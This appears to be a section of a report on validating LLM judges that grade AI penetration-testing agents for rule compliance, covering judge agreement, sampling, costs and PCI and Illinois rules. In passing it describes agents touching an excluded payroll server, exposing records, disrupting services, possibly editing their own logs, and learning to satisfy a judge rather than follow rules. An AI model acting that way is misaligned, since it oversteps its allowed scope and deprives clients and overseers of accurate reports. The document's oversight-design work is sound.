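A judge that can't replace experts may still reduce how much they have to read. One approach is to run several judge models and send a case to a person only when the models disagree. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this approach from a benchmark of how well AI assistants remember what users have told them. Three judge models from different companies decided by majority vote whether responses met each criterion. Three people then labelled 100 criteria, 25 for each possible number of yes votes from the judges, from zero to three.

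| How the judges voted | Average agreement between people and the majority verdict |
|---|---|
| All three said yes | 96.0% |
| Two said yes, one said no | 82.7% |
| Two said no, one said yes | 82.7% |
| All three said no | 92.0% |

Disagreement between judges seems to be a useful sign that a case needs a person. The majority verdict matched people on 47 of 50 cases where the judges were unanimous and about 41 of 50 where they split. The sample is small, so the gap could be partly due to chance. The cases also involved questions about an assistant's memory, which are simpler than most questions about an agent's conduct in a penetration test.

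Referring only the split cases to an expert would leave most of the errors in place. Suppose judges with these rates of agreement grade 1,000 cases, of which 900 are unanimous. People would disagree with about 54 of the unanimous verdicts and 17 of the split ones, so expert review would correct at most 17 of the 71 errors, or about a quarter. Unanimous verdicts have a lower error rate, but they contain most of the errors because there are so many more of them.

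Experts therefore also need to read a random sample of unanimous verdicts. The evaluator doesn't know which mistakes the judges share, so if the evaluator picks cases that look suspicious, the experts may never see a run in which all three judges overlooked the same alias. For a rule such as the ban on touching PAYROLL01, most of the sample should come from unanimous passes, because any violations that all three judges missed would be there. If experts read 100 unanimous passes and find no violations, up to 3% of all unanimous passes could still be wrong, by the same calculation as above.

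### When to test again

A validation result applies only to the judge, agents and tasks used in the test. In their log-analysis guide, Dubois and colleagues advise repeating the validation when the judge model changes, because another model may respond differently to the same rubric. They also recommend using the most recent models, so an evaluator who follows both recommendations will have to validate often.

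After a change of judge, the evaluator can save time by running the old and new judges on the same labelled cases and looking first at the verdicts that changed. These show whether the new judge misses violations that the old one caught. If the evaluator has adjusted the prompt or rubric in response to those cases, the new judge still needs a test on unseen ones.

A new agent or task requires new cases even if the judge stays the same. The agent may break rules in ways no earlier agent did, and another client's network will have different aliases, tools and exclusions. The random checks can give an early warning, because experts will start to find more mistakes in the sample if the judge grades the new runs poorly. But small samples detect only large changes. If the share of wrong passes rises from 1% to 3%, a monthly check of 100 passes has about a 5% chance of finding no mistakes and about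 a 20% chance of finding no more than one, which would look normal.

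## When a judge's verdict can count as evidence of compliance

How accurate a judge needs to be depends on how its verdict will be used. A testing firm choosing between two agents can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable to a client who relies on a single test.

Suppose agent A breaks a rule in 5% of runs and agent B in 20%. As in the earlier example, the judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 4% of clean runs, so it flags 8.3% of A's runs and 21.2% of B's. Both figures are higher than the true rates, but they correctly show that A breaks the rule much less often, provided the judge's error rates are the same for both agents. Now suppose B tests 1,000 client networks, and the firm certifies every test in which the judge finds no violation. The firm issues 788 certificates, and 20 of them go to clients whose rules the agent broke.

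False passes and false fails also cost different people money.

| Decision | Who mainly pays for a false pass | Who mainly pays for a false fail |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between agents | The firm, which may pick a careless agent | The developer of the rejected agent |
| Accepting a finished test | The client, who never hears about the breach | The firm, which may lose its fee or have to repeat the test |
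| Showing an auditor that the test followed its rules | Anyone who relies on the audit | The client, who may have to pay for another test |

When a client accepts a firm's test as evidence of compliance, a firm that sets its own judge's threshold has a reason to set it too leniently, because a strict threshold hurts the firm, while the harm from a lenient one falls on the client.

Having an expert read a run that the judge passed is worth the money if a missed violation would be expensive enough. With agent A, 5 of every 917 passes are wrong, or about 0.55%. An expert costs about $94 per trajectory, according to the figures in *PentestJudge*. If the expert would catch every violation the judge missed, reading a passed run is worthwhile when a missed violation would cost more than roughly $17,000. If the expert would catch only 90% of them, the threshold is about $19,000. An unreported intrusion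 into a payroll server could well cost more than that, but an agent giving up slightly early probably wouldn't.

### Who should decide each criterion

Code can look up the account to check whether the agent gained administrator rights. The firm has to run this check before it deletes the account in the post-test cleanup. An expert needs to look only if the check can't run or contradicts the agent's report.

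A person should confirm any verdict about PAYROLL01. If the judge reports a violation, reading the calls it cites takes only a few minutes and is worth doing to avoid wrongly accusing the firm. If the judge reports no violation, the person should check which names and addresses it searched for, and look in the client's network logs for connections to the server. The client should settle any dispute about what the exclusion means, such as whether it covers the backup.

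An expert should decide whether the agent avoided disrupting services, although code can collect much of the evidence. *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing* (Ho), a small pilot study from a Stanford course, used a program to check every 20 seconds whether the system under attack still worked for an ordinary user. A simulated water-treatment plant passed only 17% of these checks while Claude Haiku was testing it, but passed all of them while three other models were. In this sandbox, the agent was the likely cause of the failures. On a client's network, a server might fail during a test for an unrelated reason, and an agent might take a serious risk without causing an outage.

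Measuring availability also misses other kinds of harm. In Ho's other scenario, a business website stayed fully available while GPT-5.1 Codex Mini exposed sensitive records 21,619 times, counting repeats. Separate code checks recorded these exposures, but such checks can also be wrong. Several runs with no recorded harm scored only 0.69 for risk management, although the published formula gives 1 to a run with no risk, so the code must have counted something that the results tables don't show. Ho recommends checking the safety scores against expert review.

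The criterion about trying several techniques matters most when the agent fails. If its first technique gave it administrator rights, few clients will care how many others it tried, and the judge's opinion is enough. If it found nothing, the client needs to know whether the network is secure or the agent gave up. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), which covers organisations that handle payment card data, warns that a test with no findings typically reflects the tester's shortcomings. When the agent finds nothing, an expert should decide whether a competent tester would have tried more techniques.

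### What the rules say about testers and judges

The rules on security testing mostly concern who may test and what they may touch. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) recommends a written plan for every assessment. The guide was written for US federal agencies, but other organisations can follow it voluntarily. The plan identifies the systems testers may examine and lists excluded systems, such as a payroll database, by network address and preferably also by name. It should also state prohibited activities in a way that "leaves no room for interpretation", and all parties sign it. If a question about scope comes up during the test, the testers and the client's contact should meet to discuss it.

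The guide is much older than LLM judges, so any lesson for them is an inference. If a plan gave both the name and the address of PAYROLL01, the judge wouldn't have to work out the connection from call 12. But even a careful plan may not mention the backup, and an agent that can't stop and ask will have to guess. If the client gives a ruling during the test, the judge won't know about it unless somebody adds it to the record.

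The payment card standard requires penetration tests from inside and outside the network at least once every 12 months and after any significant change. The tester can be an employee or an outside firm, but must be qualified and organisationally independent. The PCI Security Standards Council suggests certifications and previous experience as signs of qualification. It calls penetration testing "a highly manual process", although testers may use some automated tools. To check compliance, an assessor examines the scope of work and the results, and interviews the people responsible.

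These requirements don't mention LLM judges, and under the standard's guidance a penetration test has no "pass" or "fail" outcome. A judge's verdict therefore can't satisfy them by itself, though it could support a firm's claim that the test stayed within scope. It is less clear whether an agent could count as a qualified tester. On a cautious reading, a qualified person has to be in charge of the test and use the agent as a tool.

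The PCI Security Standards Council has given more direct advice to the assessors who check compliance with its standards. Its *New Guidance* describes AI as "a tool, not an assessor" and holds human assessors responsible for all findings and final decisions. It also says assessors should tell clients that they are using AI, get their consent and validate the system. Wolf & Company's *What the PCI Security Standards Council’s AI Guidance Means for Assessors* dates the guidance to March 2025. The guidance does not address penetration testers, but it would presumably apply to an assessor who used a model to review a testing firm's records.

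According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the third US state with transparency and safety duties for large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require a yearly independent audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these audits from 2028 for developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties under the act, including following its own published safety framework.

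The auditor must be competent, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can't make payment depend on the result. The audit report has to describe the methodology and the information reviewed, list the people involved, and include the lead auditor's signature. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

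LLM judges could matter in the audits Illinois requires, even though the audit provisions don't mention model-based grading. A developer's framework has to address catastrophic risks, which include cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Developers may well assess that risk with long security tasks graded by an LLM judge, and the auditor would then have to decide how far to trust the grades. The audit duty doesn't cover a penetration test of a company's office network.

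An auditor who used a judge would presumably have to disclose it as part of the methodology. Running a judge might also be difficult, because the Illinois General Assembly allows developers to restrict auditors from copying or removing confidential material. This could prevent an auditor from sending transcripts to another company's model.

### Affordable review and false assurance

Whether full human review is affordable depends on the number of runs. A client's yearly test may produce only a few trajectories, and paying an expert $94 to read each one is reasonable when the test has to satisfy an auditor. But a firm whose agents test 500 clients every week would produce at least 26,000 trajectories a year, and reading them all would cost about $2.4 million. Longer tasks also take more work to review. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* argues that automated review tools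 can help evaluators find problems at a larger scale as agents work for longer.

Human review isn't perfect either, as the professional testers in *ScopeJudge* showed. An expert will probably read the tenth long trajectory of the day less carefully than the first. If an expert misses 20% of violations, a judge misses 10%, and their errors are independent, together they miss 2%. They would miss more if the expert saw the judge's "no violation" first and then skimmed the record, so the expert should write down a verdict before seeing the judge's.

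People may trust an LLM judge's verdict too much, because a certificate looks the same whether the judge searched all 138 calls or opened ten. If 5% of the 26,000 tests contained a violation and the judge missed a tenth of them, 130 clients a year would receive a certificate for a test in which the agent broke the rules. Without any review, all 1,300 violations would go unreported, but the clients would know that nobody had checked.

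A widely used LLM judge could also spread the same mistake across many firms. A human expert who misunderstands "brute-forcing" gives bad verdicts only to their own clients. If 50 firms use the same model with similar prompts, all 50 may give the same bad verdict, and comparing the firms' results won't reveal it.

The conditions below are inferences from the rules described above and from the judges' known errors, because none of those rules defines when a model's verdict is good enough to show to an auditor. A firm that certifies compliance should meet all the conditions, though one that only wants to compare agents can relax several.

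### Conditions for the record and the rules

The judge needs a complete, unaltered record, because even a perfect judge can't report a connection that somebody deleted from the log. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that test machines log testers' commands automatically. When the tester is an agent, the logging software should also run where the agent can't change it. An agent that becomes domain administrator may be able to edit files on any Windows machine in the domain, including its own log if the firm stores it there.

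When the test ends, the firm can give the client a cryptographic hash of the log, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. The hash shows that nobody has altered the log since then, but not that the log was complete. The client can check for gaps by comparing the log with the network's own logs. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* recommends listing the testers' network addresses in the plan, which makes their traffic easy to recognise. After the agent moves to another machine, its connections come from an address that isn't in the plan, so the client also has to follow the accounts and machines that the agent took over.

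Some common ways of preparing logs can remove evidence that a compliance check needs. Dubois and colleagues list removing incomplete runs as a step in building a database of logs. This makes sense for studying completed attempts, but a compliance check must keep a run that crashed just after the agent opened the payroll database. They also mention filtering out personal information. If the firm deletes payroll records from the log, it may delete the proof that the agent read them. It is safer to keep a sealed original and give the judge a copy in which labels such as "salary record removed" replace the sensitive text.

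The client and the firm should fix the criteria before the test, as they do the rules of engagement. A firm that finds out its agent copied the backup has a reason to prefer a narrow reading of "touching PAYROLL01". If an unforeseen question comes up, the client should decide it, and the firm should record the ruling and its date. The firm should then regrade the whole run under that ruling, because the judge may have applied a different reading elsewhere.

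### Conditions for the judge

The firm should give the client the judge's error rates for each critical criterion, measured in a validation test on similar tasks, and the number of violations in that test. Without this information, the client can't tell a judge that misses 1% of violations from one that misses 20%.

The judge should be independent of the agent's developer. Language models can favour their own output when judging, although *SecRespond* and *iOSWorld* found little sign of this. A developer that controls both models could also train the agent on the judge's verdicts, which might teach it to satisfy the judge instead of following the rules. Two models with similar training may both miss the same risky command. An outsider would find it hard to rule out any of these problems.

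Whoever writes the prompt and sets the threshold can make any judge lenient, even one from another company, so that person's independence matters at least as much as the model's origin. The payment card standard would accept an independent employee, while the Illinois act rules out financial interests in either direction. For a client's penetration test, a reasonable arrangement is to let the client or its auditor approve the judge's settings. The testing firm's pay also shouldn't depend on the verdict.

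The firm has to record the exact model version, prompt, settings and tools, because the measured error rates apply only to that combination. A provider may later withdraw the model, so the firm should also save the judge's full output and every search it ran. With an open model, the firm can keep a copy and rerun it years later. Kimi K2's results in *PentestJudge* suggest that an open model need not be a much worse judge.

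Every verdict needs evidence that a person can check. For a violation, the judge should cite the calls and quote the relevant lines, and a simple program can confirm that the quoted text appears in those calls. For "no violation", the judge should list its searches, the calls it opened and any gaps in the record, so that a reviewer can notice if it never searched for the address 10.0.4.17.

### Conditions for the people responsible

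A named person should be accountable for the verdict, because a model can't lose its professional reputation or explain in an interview why it ignored a particular call. The Illinois act requires a lead auditor's signature, and the PCI Security Standards Council holds human assessors responsible for their findings even when they use AI. Using a judge doesn't by itself bring a testing firm under either provision, but both make an auditor less likely to accept a verdict that no one takes responsibility for.

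The signature adds support to the verdict only if the signer has the time, skill and authority to overrule the judge. At 47 minutes per trajectory, an expert can read about ten in an eight-hour day. Someone who signs 200 a day spends less than two and a half minutes on each. That may be enough to confirm a violation from two calls the judge cited, but not to confirm that a long record contains no violations. The certificate should therefore record whether the signer read the whole record, checked the judge's evidence or only approved the process.

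The client, the firm and the agent's developer also need a way to challenge a verdict, since any of them may suffer from an error by a judge they didn't choose. Someone who didn't sign the original verdict should hear the appeal and have access to the full record. Rerunning the same judge isn't a real appeal, because it may well repeat its mistake. If an appeal succeeds because the judge misread a criterion, the firm should also recheck its earlier verdicts on that criterion.

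An appeal is possible only while the evidence still exists. The payment card standard requires organisations to keep penetration-test results for at least 12 months, and Illinois will require developers to keep the full audit report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. Neither rule mentions a judge's working notes. A firm should keep those notes and the original log at least until the deadline for appeals has passed.

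Appeals will mostly correct false fails, because a firm that has lost its fee over a violation that never happened has good reason to contest the verdict. A client who has received a clean certificate has no reason to suspect that the agent logged in to PAYROLL01, so someone still has to read a random sample of uncontested runs to find false passes.
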